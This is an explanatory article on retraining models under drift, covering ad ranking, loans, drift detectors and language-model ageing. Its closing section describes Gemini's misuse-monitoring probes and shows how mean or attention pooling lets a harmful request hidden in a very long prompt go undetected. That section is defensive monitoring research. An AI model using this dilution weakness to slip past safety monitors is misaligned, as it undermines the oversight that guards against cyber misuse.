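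In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates many clinical models as medical devices. A manufacturer normally needs a new review before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. To avoid repeated reviews, it can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their expected benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan together with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. Congress gave the agency explicit authority for such plans in 2022, and in December 2024 the agency issued final guidance on plans for devices that use AI.

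Periodic recalibration suits this arrangement because a manufacturer can state the formula, the minimum number of patients and the acceptable range of a and b in advance. Continual refitting is harder to specify. In either case, the choice of test data matters as much as the limits on the change. The retrained model in the example would have passed a plan that required only good calibration on the latest records, even though it then stopped the alarms.

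## Advertising, loans and network traffic: when retraining pays

A hospital may wait weeks for an outcome and need a regulator's approval before it changes a model. An advertising platform usually learns within minutes whether someone clicked on an ad, and it can update its model within the hour. A lender may wait even longer than the hospital, because a borrower may default years after receiving the loan. How often an organisation should retrain depends on these delays and on the costs of retraining and of errors.

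### Click prediction and the age of a model

Advertising platforms rank ads partly by the predicted probability that a user will click. They often score these predictions by normalised entropy, which is the model's average log-loss divided by the log-loss from always predicting the overall click rate. Log-loss is −ln of the probability the model assigned to the actual outcome. A normalised entropy of 1 means the model does no better than the constant prediction, and lower is better.

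*Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014) describes a system that combined decision trees with logistic regression and outperformed either method alone by more than 3%. Fresher training data also improved the predictions slightly, but less than a good choice of model or inputs did.

*X-split Argus* (Ploshkin, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) describes a new ranking model for a large ad-bidding system that compresses each user's long history into a small set of stored vectors. The model lowered normalised entropy by 0.81% compared with the production model and raised clicks by 2.96% in a live test. Its entropy advantage shrank by about 0.05 percentage points for each day of the model's age. At that rate, it would disappear in about 16 days. The platform fine-tunes the model daily on the latest three days of data, with a lag of one to two days. The new architecture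 improved performance but did not reduce the need for retraining.

Both the stored user summaries and the model itself can go stale in such a system. According to *Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking* (2026), old summaries did little harm, but a model six months old lost 3.40 points of its predictive gain. The production system therefore recomputes a user's summary when that user clicks an ad and updates everyone else's once a week. Its developers consider regular retraining much more important than fresh summaries.

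Older data can still be useful in a market that changes this fast. Meta's *Memento* (2026) draws on 365 days of past training data to improve its ad recommendations. Updating a model on only the newest records leaves the parameters for users and advertisers missing from those records unchanged while the rest of the model changes. One common remedy, which *Feature Staleness Aware Incremental Learning for CTR Prediction* (2025) uses as a baseline, is to mix a random sample of older records into each update.

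### Updates every few minutes at ByteDance

ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, went further and trained its recommendation models continuously. In *Monolith*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2022) tested this on seven days of public ad-click data from Criteo. They trained a model on the first five days, then replayed the last two in order. One copy of the model kept learning and sent its updated parameters at fixed intervals to the copy making predictions. For comparison, another copy stayed frozen after the fifth day. The table shows the average AUROC.

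| Time between updates | Continuous training | Frozen model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 0.7966 | 0.7942 | 0.0024 |
| 1 hour | 0.7978 | 0.7944 | 0.0034 |
| 30 minutes | 0.7980 | 0.7943 | 0.0037 |

Updating every five hours gave about two-thirds of the largest gain. Going from one hour to 30 minutes raised AUROC by only 0.0002.

In a live test on one of ByteDance's own ad models, continuous training improved AUROC by 14% to 18% on each of seven days. In relative terms, that is about 30 times the gain on the Criteo data. The size of the gain depends heavily on the age of the comparison model, which the researchers do not report. The test is good evidence that continuous training helped ByteDance, but other companies can't use it to estimate their own benefit.

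Frequent updates are practical because most of the model can be left unchanged each time. A recommendation model stores an embedding, or list of learned numbers, for every user and item, and these make up most of its several terabytes. Only a small share of them change in any minute, so the system sends just those to the servers that make predictions. This amounts to about 400 megabytes a minute if 100,000 embeddings change. The remaining weights change much more slowly, so the system updates them once a day, when traffic is low.

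Liu, Zou and colleagues also found that they could save backups of the model once a day with almost no loss of quality. In their example, a model is spread over 1,000 servers, one of which fails every ten days. Each failure loses up to a day's learning about 15,000 of 15 million users, which is too few to affect the overall result.

### Clicks that arrive after training

Fast retraining creates a problem with labels. When a platform shows an ad, it doesn't know whether the user will click later. Waiting to collect nearly all the clicks means the model relies on older data, but training at once counts some future clicks as non-clicks. Suppose 10,000 people see an ad and 200 eventually click, half of them after the platform has created its training examples. The model then learns a click rate of 1% instead of 2%.

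One correction is to record every view as a refusal immediately and add a second, positive example when a click arrives. If a share p of viewers click, positive examples make up a share b = p/(1 + p) of the data. The model learns b, and the platform recovers the click rate as

p = b / (1 − b).

In the example, the data contain 10,000 refusals and 200 clicks, so b is 1.96% and p is 2%.

Twitter's *Improving engagement on digital ads with delayed feedback* compares this correction with several others using relative cross-entropy, the percentage by which a model's log-loss is lower than that of a constant prediction. On Twitter's own data, a network trained with ordinary log-loss scored 7.81, one that modelled the delay explicitly scored 12.11, and three other corrections, including the one above, scored between 13.5 and 13.6. These corrections change the training objective or the predictions.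 They complement retraining by making it possible to retrain quickly without learning the wrong click rate.

### The price of one retraining

Even when labels are available, retraining costs money. An organisation has to collect and clean data, pay for computing and staff time, and accept the risk that the new model has an unnoticed fault. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, put these costs on the same scale as the cost of errors. Suppose that each retraining costs c, each wrong prediction costs e, and the model makes N predictions per period. The total cost of k retrainings is

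C = eN · ( αk + Σ errₜ ), where α = c / (eN).

Here errₜ is the error rate of the model in use in period t. The ratio α expresses the cost of one retraining as an error rate. If α is 0.08, one retraining costs as much as raising the error rate by 8 percentage points for one period.

Suppose a model has an error rate of 10% when new, and the rate rises by four points in each later period. Over four periods, its error rates are 10%, 14%, 18% and 22%, which add up to 64%. If the organisation retrains before the third period and the new model starts again at 10%, the rates are 10%, 14%, 10% and 14%, which add up to 48%. Retraining once therefore lowers the total by 16 points, and is worthwhile if α is below 0.16.

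With 10,000 predictions per period and a cost of $5 per error, eN is $50,000. A retraining that costs $4,000 therefore has an α of 0.08. The table gives the total cost over four periods for this retraining cost and two others, with the best timing for each number of retrainings.

| Retrainings | Error rates | $1,000 each (α = 0.02) | $4,000 each (α = 0.08) | $10,000 each (α = 0.20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
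| 0 | 10, 14, 18, 22% | $32,000 | $32,000 | $32,000 |
| 1 | 10, 14, 10, 14% | $25,000 | $28,000 | $34,000 |
| 2 | 10, 10, 14, 10% | $24,000 | $30,000 | $42,000 |
| 3 | 10, 10, 10, 10% | $23,000 | $32,000 | $50,000 |

The first retraining reduces error by 16 points, but the second and third reduce it by only four points each. If each retraining costs $4,000, retraining once has the lowest total cost, and retraining before every period costs as much as never retraining. The most accurate schedule is the cheapest only when retraining costs little relative to errors.

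Regol and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how often retraining can be worthwhile. Let L be the largest difference in error between two successive models on the same data, and T the number of periods. The best schedule then has at most

T − √(α / L)

retrainings. In the example, L is 0.04, so the limit at α = 0.08 is 4 − √2 ≈ 2.6, or two retrainings. The formula rules out retraining altogether once α exceeds 0.36, or $18,000. The true break-even point is $8,000, so the formula is a safe first check, but it doesn't tell an organisation when to retrain.

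The example assumes that every new model starts at 10% error, which is optimistic in two ways. If later cases are harder to predict, as in the earlier two-cell example after the cells swapped shares, even a new model makes more errors and retraining recovers less. Labels may also arrive late. If they arrive one period late, a model introduced in the third period has been trained on data from the second and starts at 14%. The error rates are then 10%, 14%, 14% and 18%, so retraining saves 8 points instead of 16 and only just breaks even at a cost of $4,000.

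### Forecasting whether to retrain

Future error rates are unknown in practice, so Regol and colleagues forecast them from a short history, seven earlier periods in their main experiments, with the data and a trained model from each. They test every old model on later periods, then fit a linear regression to predict the resulting error rates from the training period, the test period, the gap between the two and some measures of how far the data have shifted. The regression can also forecast the error of models not yet trained.

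With so little history, the forecasts are uncertain, so the method represents each as a probability distribution. It uses these to estimate the range of total costs for retraining now and for keeping the current model, then selects the option whose 95th-percentile cost is lower. For example, keeping the model might cost 0.50 on average but 0.70 at the 95th percentile, while retraining costs 0.54 on average and 0.60 at the 95th percentile. The organisation would then retrain, accepting a slightly higher average cost to limit the cost in a bad case.

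The researchers tested it on two artificial datasets and five real ones: electricity prices, flight delays, fake reviews, video game critiques and wildlife photographs. They compared its total cost over a range of α with those of CARA, an earlier cost-aware method, and several drift detectors, including ADWIN. The table shows total costs for electricity prices, in units of eN.

| Method | Retrainings, α = 0.9 | Total cost | Retrainings, α = 0.1 | Total cost |
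|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.1 | 2.69 | 2.5 | 2.24 |
| CARA | 0.0 | 2.78 | 0.3 | 2.73 |
| ADWIN | 1.0 | 3.27 | 1.0 | 2.47 |
| Best schedule in hindsight | 0.0 | 2.68 | 5.6 | 1.93 |

ADWIN does not take costs into account, so it retrained equally often whether retraining was expensive or cheap. This was too often when retraining was expensive and too rarely when it was cheap. The forecasting method correctly retrained more often when retraining was cheap, but still less than half as often as the best schedule.

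Forecasting had the lowest overall cost on six of the seven datasets, and CARA had a slightly lower cost on the seventh, flight delays. The gain was largest on the wildlife photographs, where forecasting's overall cost was 18% lower than the next best method's, though that experiment had only three trials. On the reviews and game critiques, the gain was less than 0.5%. Forecasting depends on future shifts resembling past ones, so it is unlikely to predict a sudden change of a new kind.

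### Fixed schedules against triggers

Many organisations use simpler rules. They retrain on a fixed schedule, when the error rate passes a threshold, or when a drift detector signals drift. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared these three rules with never retraining in 3,933 simulated deployments. Each deployment used a linear classifier and had a budget of 5, 10 or 20 retrainings.

Most runs used artificial streams of 10,000 cases with a concept shift halfway through. In an abrupt shift, the rule that produced the labels changed all at once. In a gradual shift, it changed over 1,000 cases, and in a recurring shift, it switched back and forth every 1,000 cases. Other runs used network traffic records, where the model had to identify attacks, and LendingClub loan records, where it had to predict default. The table shows the percentage accuracy after the shift on the artificial streams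 for models that stayed frozen between retrainings.

| Rule | Abrupt shift | Gradual shift | Recurring shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3 | 71.2 | 56.0 |
| Error threshold | 61.8 | 61.4 | 60.1 |
| Drift detector (ADWIN) | 61.4 | 55.2 | 57.8 |
| Never retrain | 48.9 | 50.1 | 52.5 |

The fixed schedule did best under abrupt and gradual shifts, by 8.6 to 16 points. Both triggers did better than the schedule under recurring shifts because they tended to fire soon after each switch, but their advantage was at most 4.1 points and was not statistically significant. On the network traffic, the fixed schedule beat the drift detector by 27 points after an abrupt shift.

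The error threshold failed because it reacted to noise. The rule retrained the model whenever the error rate over the last 200 cases passed 27%. Before the shift, the model was wrong on about 24% of cases, but the error rate in a sample of 200 varies by about three points by chance, so it often passes 27% when nothing has changed. When new models took effect quickly, this rule used its entire retraining budget before the shift.

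### How ADWIN detects drift

ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, keeps a window of recent values, which in Dasari's simulations are the model's errors. It tries different ways of splitting the window into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than chance would explain, it signals drift and discards the older part. In its simplest form, the difference must exceed

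ε = √( ln(4n / δ) / (2m) ), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁.

Here n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the two parts, n is their sum, and δ sets the tolerance for false alarms.

Dasari ran ADWIN with a window of 500 and a δ of 0.002. If the window is split in the middle, m is 125 and ε is about 0.235, so ADWIN detects a shift only when the error rate rises by about 23.5 percentage points from the first half to the second. After the abrupt shift, a frozen model's error rate rose from about 24% to 51%, just above this threshold, and in some runs ADWIN missed the shift.

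A gradual shift is much harder to detect. If the same rise is spread evenly over 1,000 cases, the averages of two neighbouring halves of 250 cases each differ by only about seven points, so the detector does not signal, even though the error rate eventually doubles. A window of 5,000 cases would lower the limit to about eight points, but the organisation would then have to wait for enough cases to arrive after the shift.

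### Continuous small updates

In about half of the comparisons, Dasari applied a small gradient update to the model after every case, in addition to any full retraining. With these updates, the choice of retraining rule made almost no difference. On the artificial streams, accuracy after the shift was about 77% under every rule, and also when the model was never fully retrained. This was better than the best result for frozen models. None of 54 comparisons between rules showed a difference large enough to matter in practice.

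The benefit of continuous updates depended on the task. On network traffic, a continuously updated model was right in about 96% of cases, compared with 84% for a frozen model retrained on a schedule. On loans, the two were almost level, at 71.5% and 70.4%.

These results come from a single-author preprint and have important limits. The model was linear, and a deep network may not adapt as well to small updates. Every label arrived immediately after the prediction, which is unrealistic for network traffic and even more so for loans. Dasari also injected artificial shifts into the two real datasets and had only three versions of each, so the experiments do not reproduce two real deployments.

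The fixed schedule had two further advantages. The shift always came halfway through, when about half of the scheduled retrainings were still left. The number of retrainings was also strictly limited, so each false alarm did serious harm by using up one that the model would need later. An organisation that pays for each retraining but has no limit on their number could tolerate more false alarms. The result therefore doesn't contradict the Toronto study, in which updating after a detected shift did better than following a fixed schedule.

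### How delays use up a retraining budget

While a new model is being trained and deployed, the old one continues to make predictions. In Dasari's simulations, no retraining could start while another was in progress. With a budget of 20 retrainings on a stream of 10,000 cases, one was scheduled every 500 cases. In the slowest of the three main settings, each retraining took 520 cases. The second was due 20 cases before the first had finished, so the system skipped it. It skipped every other retraining for the same reason, and only about 10 of the 20 took place. An interval of 525 cases would have allowed 19.

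In the slow setting, the average share of the budget used fell to 83% for the fixed schedule and 23% for ADWIN, whose few signals often came during a retraining. The fixed schedule still lost less than one point of accuracy under abrupt and gradual shifts.

The delay helped the error threshold, whose accuracy under an abrupt shift rose from 49.3% with fast retraining to 71.7% with slow retraining. Each retraining blocked the next for 520 cases, so the rule wasted only 3.7 retrainings on average before the shift and made 4.2 afterwards. A developer could build in the same protection by setting a minimum time between retrainings or reserving part of the budget.

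### A fraud dataset with drift but no consistent damage

A drift detector can also flag a real change that does not reliably reduce a model's accuracy. Dasari considered using a public dataset of 590,000 card transactions, 3.5% of them fraudulent. Between the first and second halves of the period, 190 of 428 inputs had shifted at a significance level of 0.001. Yet a model trained on earlier transactions did not consistently become less accurate on later ones. Dasari rejected the dataset because there was no consistent loss of accuracy for retraining to repair.

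The large sample partly explains this. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test used here measures the largest gap between an input's cumulative distributions in two samples. If each half contains about 295,000 transactions, a gap of half a percentage point is significant at this level. Such a small change is real but may not affect predictions. An input can also shift a lot without causing errors if the model hardly uses it, or if the relation between the inputs and fraud stays the same.

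Monitoring errors instead of inputs did not solve the problem. Because fraud was so rare, the model's error rate was volatile, and ADWIN used its whole budget on false alarms in 51 of 54 trial configurations. The detector, which had missed gradual shifts in the artificial streams, was too sensitive here. An organisation would need to test a detector on its own past data before letting it trigger retraining. It could compare each alarm with the loss of accuracy that followed and the saving a new model would have brought.

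### Recalibration and retraining on nine years of loans

Lenders need accurate default probabilities as well as a good ranking, because they use the probabilities to set interest rates and decide whom to accept. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, used 1.35 million LendingClub loans to compare recalibration with retraining. They trained boosted decision trees on loans made before 2010 and tested four policies on each year from 2010 to 2018.

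The first policy left the model unchanged. The second recalibrated it every year on the previous year's loans, and the third retrained it every year on the previous three years' loans. The fourth, a mixed policy, measured how far the inputs had drifted and checked AUROC and calibration. It recalibrated the model if drift was moderate and calibration was poor, and retrained it if drift was severe. The researchers assumed that retraining costs five times as much as recalibration. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between predicted and observed default rates, for loans grouped by predicted risk.

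| Policy | Mean AUROC | Mean calibration error | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0 |
| Yearly recalibration | 0.608 | 0.026 | 9 |
| Yearly retraining | 0.661 | 0.025 | 45 |
| Mixed | 0.641 | 0.032 | 12 |

Recalibration cannot improve the ranking, but it achieved most of the improvement in calibration at a fifth of the cost of yearly retraining. The mixed policy, which retrained the model once and recalibrated it twice in nine years, achieved about 60% of the gain in AUROC but only about 30% of the gain in calibration. Its updates should cost 7 at the stated prices, but the reported cost is 12, perhaps because it includes the initial training. Either figure is much lower than the cost of yearly retraining.

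These results suggest combining occasional retraining with yearly recalibration, a policy Rahman and Tabassum did not test. One retraining and nine recalibrations would cost 14 and might provide most of the gain from each.

The researchers preferred the mixed policy mainly for its stability, which they measured by adding up the year-to-year changes in AUROC and calibration error. The mixed policy had the smallest average change, 0.029 compared with 0.031 for yearly retraining, but the confidence intervals overlap almost completely (0.026 to 0.069 and 0.028 to 0.066). They also chose the drift thresholds using the same nine years on which they report the results, so a lender choosing them in 2010 could expect to do worse.

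The measure of stability is questionable because it counts an improvement as instability. With slightly different thresholds, the mixed policy recalibrated only once. This version used fewer resources and had the same AUROC and a lower average calibration error (0.026), but the researchers rejected it because its performance varied more. Most lenders would probably prefer its more accurate probabilities.

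Some of the benefit of retraining may also come from having more data. The model that was never updated was trained only on LendingClub's first two and a half years of loans, whereas each retrained model used three years of loans from a period when the company was growing. The updated models in Boston had a similar advantage over the old one.

The most serious limitation is that the simulation ignores the delay in labels. The simulated lender knew by the start of 2015 how every loan made in 2014 would end, although borrowers had barely begun to repay many of them. Rahman and Tabassum acknowledge that real outcomes arrive later. A lender that waited for three-year loans to mature would always train on records at least three years old, and by then a new model may have lost much of its advantage.

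Training only on loans that have ended would be faster but misleading. Suppose that one year into 100 three-year loans, 6 borrowers have defaulted, 10 have repaid early and 84 are still paying. The default rate among the 16 finished loans is 38%, even if only 20 of the 100 borrowers eventually default. A lender can avoid this by predicting only whether a borrower will default in the first year. Those labels are complete after 12 months, but they leave out later defaults.

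## Language models: size, newer text and monitors for longer inputs

Unlike lenders, developers of language models don't have to wait for labels, because their models learn to predict the next word, which any new text supplies. The main obstacle to retraining is the computing time it takes. *TiC-CLIP* (Garg, Farajtabar and colleagues, 2023) cites an image-and-text model that took about a month to train on 400 graphics processors. If larger models stayed accurate for longer, developers could retrain less often.

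### Size and newer text in 2021

Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Gap*, tested this with Transformer-XL, an early transformer language model, at a size of 287 million parameters. They trained one version on text up to September 2017. A control version learned from the same amount of text, but some of it came from 2018 and 2019. Both versions then predicted the same held-out documents from those two years. The score was perplexity,

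exp( −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th word and N is the number of words. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. The last column of the table shows the old model after a form of continual updating.

| Text | Control | Old model | Increase | Old model, updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
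| News | 21.1 | 22.5 | 6% | 22.2 |
| Larger news collection | 18.4 | 21.3 | 16% | 20.7 |
| Scientific abstracts | 21.4 | 23.1 | 8% | 21.0 |

The old model fell further behind each month. It lost most on proper nouns and numbers, and more on politics and sport than on lifestyle. The experiment's design partly explains the 16%, because 35% of the control's training text in that collection came from the test period, compared with 6% in the smaller news collection.

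A model with 448 million parameters had 5.5% lower perplexity but aged at about the same rate. By late 2019, the smaller control predicted the news better than the larger, older model. A 60% increase in size is a narrow test, but other early results also provide little evidence that size slows ageing. *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models* (2023) found a roughly linear yearly decline at every size it tested. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found a larger decline with 1.5 billion parameters than with 20 million, possibly because the small model never learned the details that go out of date.

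Updating did slow the decline. Lazaridou and colleagues trained the old model on new documents in order of publication, taking a few gradient steps on each. On the scientific abstracts, the updated model overtook the control. On words that had only recently become common, such as "Novichok", its perplexity fell from 110 to 66. Updating only the 198,000 bias terms (constants added within each layer) worked almost as well as updating all the parameters. However, updating also made the model worse at predicting older text.

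Some tasks did not require updating the model. Lazaridou and colleagues tested two models, one trained on news up to the end of 2008 and the other up to the end of 2009, on questions about 2009 news articles. Both scored the same when given the article in the input. But when models had to name the holders of government posts in 2019 from memory, those trained on older text did much worse. "Who is the prime minister of New Zealand?" is a case of concept shift, because the answer to the same question changes over time. Supplying a recent article puts the missing information into the input, much as adding English proficiency did for the Californian income model.

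Architecture matters because it determines how much text a model can use at once. When a newly common word appeared a second time in a document, perplexity was 76 if the first appearance was still in the model's memory and 2,719 if it was not.

### How current models age

Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, trained a separate model of 411 million parameters on each year of three web collections, the longest of which runs from 2013 to 2025. They measured excess loss,

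ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t),

where L(s, t) is the loss on text from year t of a model trained on text from year s. Subtracting L(t, t) allows for some years being harder to predict than others. Excess loss grew smoothly with the gap between the years. It grew faster when the test text was newer than the training text, which is the situation of every deployed model.

Thomas and colleagues also tested two models from 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, on dated questions. Both were less accurate at predicting citations in more recent scientific papers, but more accurate on more recent questions about news. The news questions end in 2020, long before OpenAI released these models, so the improvement is not evidence that the models resist ageing. Citations in recent papers may also be harder to predict, which could explain the decline on that task.

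*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) tested models, including GPT-5, on the latest versions of clinical guidelines. Larger models were generally more accurate, but every model was less accurate on guidelines from more recent years. Accuracy fell roughly linearly, with no sharp drop at the training cutoff. One likely reason is that people keep writing about a guideline for years, so a model's training data contain little about the newest ones. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) describes an earlier study in which models gave outdated medical answers because older literature dominated their training data. It also summarises experiments in which newer models were more capable, but their performance often declined faster on later data.

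An organisation can't rely on a developer's announced cutoff date. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that announced dates can differ from measured ones by months or years, and that one model can have several partial cutoffs. Smaller models did worse on time-sensitive questions and were less likely to refuse questions about events after their cutoff. A larger model therefore has some advantage in use, even if its size does not slow the decline in its performance over time.

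The way researchers write test questions can hide a decline in accuracy on newer text. *Test of Time* (2025) tested eight leading models of the time on scientific papers published over 26 months. Accuracy fell on papers published after the models' training cutoff when the questions asked for missing words, but not when a language model had written questions about the same papers. A steady score on machine-written questions is therefore weak evidence that a model is up to date.

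### Retraining from scratch or continuing

A developer can retrain a model from scratch on old and new data together, or continue training the existing model. Suppose that every year brings the same amount of data and that one pass through a year's data takes an amount of compute C. Retraining from scratch every year on everything collected so far takes C in the first year, 2C in the second and so on, for a total of T(T + 1)C/2 over T years. Continued training that uses C a year takes TC. Over seven years, retraining from scratch takes 28C and continued training takes 7C.

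Updating a model on new data risks catastrophic forgetting, because changes that reduce the loss on that data also alter parameters on which older knowledge depends. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) describes replay, which mixes older data into each update, as the most widely adopted defence. Replay uses part of the training budget, and *When to Review* (2026) points out that choosing old examples at random wastes some of it on material the model still retains.

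The learning rate also affects forgetting. Developers usually raise it from zero in a short warm-up and then lower it along a cosine curve. It is close to zero by the end, so they have to raise it again to continue training. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) trained very small models on English and then on Spanish. A low learning rate on Spanish reduced forgetting but required more steps. With replay, the models could learn Spanish with a high learning rate and still retain most of their English.

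### Seven years of images and captions

Garg and colleagues compared these choices on CLIP models, after first checking whether the models needed updating. OpenAI's original CLIP, trained on data up to 2020, was about 8% less accurate than newer CLIP models at matching images and captions from 2021 and 2022. The gap was wider for captions that mentioned COVID-19. Yet the original CLIP looked slightly more robust than the newer models on the usual shifted versions of ImageNet, so a developer who checked only those test sets would have seen no reason to retrain.

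In the main experiments, new data arrived in seven yearly batches up to 2022. The table shows results in per cent for one of the larger datasets. The retrieval columns give the seven successive models' average score on data from before, during and after the last year of each model's training data.

| Method | Relative compute | ImageNet | Earlier years | Same year | Later years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
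| Continue on new data only | 1 | 44.7 | 52.6 | 58.4 | 41.1 |
| Continue, replaying all old data | 1 | 48.9 | 62.1 | 57.3 | 41.2 |
| Same, with extra compute | 1.5 | 53.0 | 63.0 | 57.8 | 41.2 |
| Retrain from scratch every year | 4 | 53.6 | 64.3 | 58.6 | 41.8 |

Replaying old data raised accuracy on earlier years by 9.5 points and lowered it on the current year by 1.1. With 50% more compute, replay came within 1.3 points of full retraining on every measure, while still using about 2.7 times less compute than full retraining. Developers who can't keep all their old data can still get most of the benefit of replay. Replaying only as much old data as one new batch gave 60.9% accuracy on earlier years.

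The last column barely changes. Even full retraining did little to prepare a model for years beyond its training data, so developers have to keep updating their models whichever method they choose.

Retraining from scratch worked poorly when compute was limited. On a smaller collection of Flickr photographs, a model restarted every year with the same compute budget as the others reached 5.2% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 17.3% for continued training on new data alone and 29.3% for continued training with replay. Leaving out the learning-rate warm-up after the first year raised ImageNet accuracy by about 1.5 points and same-year retrieval by 4.3 points.

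### Ten years of monthly web text

In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on language models, using 114 monthly collections of web pages from May 2013 to July 2024. Their main models had 3 billion parameters, and each learned from 110 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from the first month, then from equal amounts from each later month. They compared these with a series of seven models, retrained from scratch about every two years.

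The table gives the logarithm of perplexity relative to a model trained on all the months together. Lower is better, and a difference of 0.01 is about a 1% difference in perplexity.

| Method | Total tokens (billions) | Earlier months | Same month | Later months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New text only | 440 | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
| New text, with a peak learning rate that falls over the years | 440 | 0.058 | −0.002 | 0.148 |
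| New text, with a penalty for changing important parameters | 440 | 0.055 | 0.011 | 0.152 |
| Half new text, half replay | 440 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.151 |
| Half replay and a falling peak rate | 440 | −0.002 | 0.016 | 0.154 |
| Retraining from scratch | 1,160 | −0.003 | 0.037 | 0.163 |

The method in the second row changes only how the optimiser runs, and the one in the third changes the training objective. Each reduced forgetting by about a third, while replay removed almost all of it. Combining replay with a falling peak learning rate matched the retrained series on earlier months, beat it on the same month and used 2.6 times less compute. The retrained series did worse on the same month because its latest model could be up to two years old.

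Part of this advantage came from longer training. The final updated model was trained on 440 billion tokens and the final retrained model on 220 billion. When Li and colleagues limited the updated model to 220 billion, it scored 0.025 on earlier months and 0.055 on the same month, worse than the retrained series on both. Continued training still saves compute, because each model builds on the last.

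The best amount of replay depended on the subject. For PyTorch, a programming library from 2016, replay worsened the same-month score on its documentation from −0.002 to 0.032, because it lowered the share of recent text and added pages from before the library existed. For the older library NumPy, replay improved the score from 0.070 to 0.038. Giving every past month equal weight worked badly overall, because by the hundredth month only 1% of the training text was new.

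The best learning rate differed between the two benchmarks. Garg and colleagues got their best results by returning to the original peak rate every year. Li and colleagues found that the best fixed peak for monthly updates was one-thirtieth of the original, and that higher rates made every measure worse. Each monthly update used fewer than 3 billion tokens, and Li and colleagues suggest that such small, frequent updates explain why their result differs from earlier advice on language models.

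None of the continual methods beat retraining on every test. On 22 standard tasks, the best continual method scored 50.1 and the retrained model scored 50.6. The dated tests measure only perplexity, so they don't show directly whether an updated model answers more questions correctly.

### Updating released models

In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) continued training six openly available models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on web text from after each model's cutoff, then asked them questions drawn from daily news. They scored the answers by macro-F1, which averages performance over the possible answers and runs from 0 to 1. On events after the cutoff, the score rose by 0.09 for OLMo2-7B and 0.07 for Gemma-3-1B, but fell slightly for Llama-3.2-1B. The average gain was 0.043. Models that had originally trained on more text for their size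 tended to gain less, though Llama-3.1-8B did not fit this pattern.

Five of the six models also improved on events from before the cutoff, even though the researchers added no replay. The new web collections themselves provided replay, because 60–70% of their addresses had appeared in earlier collections. Each model's average accuracy on 13 general tasks stayed within 0.01 of the original. These results are encouraging for developers who can't obtain a model's original training data, but the researchers report each model at its best learning rate, which makes the results look somewhat better.

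Individual answers changed more than the averages show. On true-or-false questions about events before the cutoff, 26.0% of OLMo2-7B's answers changed from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong. Some of these changes are probably guesses that happened to flip, but an organisation that depends on particular answers should still test them after an update.

The choice of text mattered more than its quantity. A selection of 6 billion tokens of high-quality educational text worked as well as a broader set of 40 billion tokens. The best learning rate for new knowledge differed from the best rate for general ability by about a factor of ten.

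### Monitors that meet longer prompts

Language models also face shifts in how people use them. Google DeepMind monitors requests to its Gemini models for cyber misuse, partly with probes. A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input, the numbers that represent each token inside the model. The model computes these anyway, so a probe adds very little computation. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes on short prompts, but users also submit whole code repositories. This change in input length is a covariate shift, because a harmful request is still harmful inside a long document.

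A probe scores every token and then pools the scores into one number. The simplest method takes the mean,

(1/n) Σ sⱼ,

where sⱼ is the score of token j and n is the number of tokens. Suppose that ten neighbouring tokens reveal a harmful request and score 5, while all the others score 0. The mean is 0.5 in a prompt of 100 tokens and 0.005 in one of 10,000. If the alarm threshold is 0.25, the probe catches the short prompt and misses the long one.

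An attention probe gives more weight to relevant tokens, using the same exponential weighting as a transformer's attention layer. In the table, the ten relevant tokens have an attention score of 5 and the others 0, so each of the ten counts e⁵ ≈ 148 times as much as an ordinary token. The problem therefore appears only at longer inputs, but it remains, since a million ordinary tokens still outweigh the ten.

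| Pooling method | 100 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.00005 |
| Attention | 4.7 | 0.65 | 0.007 |
| Maximum | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Highest average over ten neighbouring tokens | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The maximum token score does not shrink as the input gets longer, but one high score by chance can set off a false alarm. If one harmless token in 100,000 scores above the threshold at random, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens sets off a false alarm about 1% of the time, and one of a million tokens almost always does. Averaging over a short window reduces this risk, because one high-scoring token is no longer enough. Kramár and colleagues selected a design that takes an attention-weighted average in each window of ten tokens and uses the highest average.

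The probes were tested on long prompts and on conversations that became harmful only over several turns. The table shows error rates in per cent.

| Probe | Long harmful prompts missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Harmful conversations missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.1 | 0.5 | 63.3 |
| Attention | 87.9 | 0.0 | 35.9 |
| Maximum | 0.4 | 7.8 | 30.5 |
| Windowed attention (selected) | 3.0 | 1.2 | 26.3 |
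| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.3 | 1.2 | 29.3 |

Changing the pooling method reduced the share of long harmful prompts missed from 87.9% to 3.0% without any long training examples. Adding long examples to the ordinary attention probe's training data reduced it to 1.3%, but training cost 22 times as much because the activations for long prompts did not fit in the processors' memory. Most of the reported rates are multiples of 1/231, which suggests a test of 231 harmful prompts. The difference between 3.0% and 1.3% would then be about four prompts.

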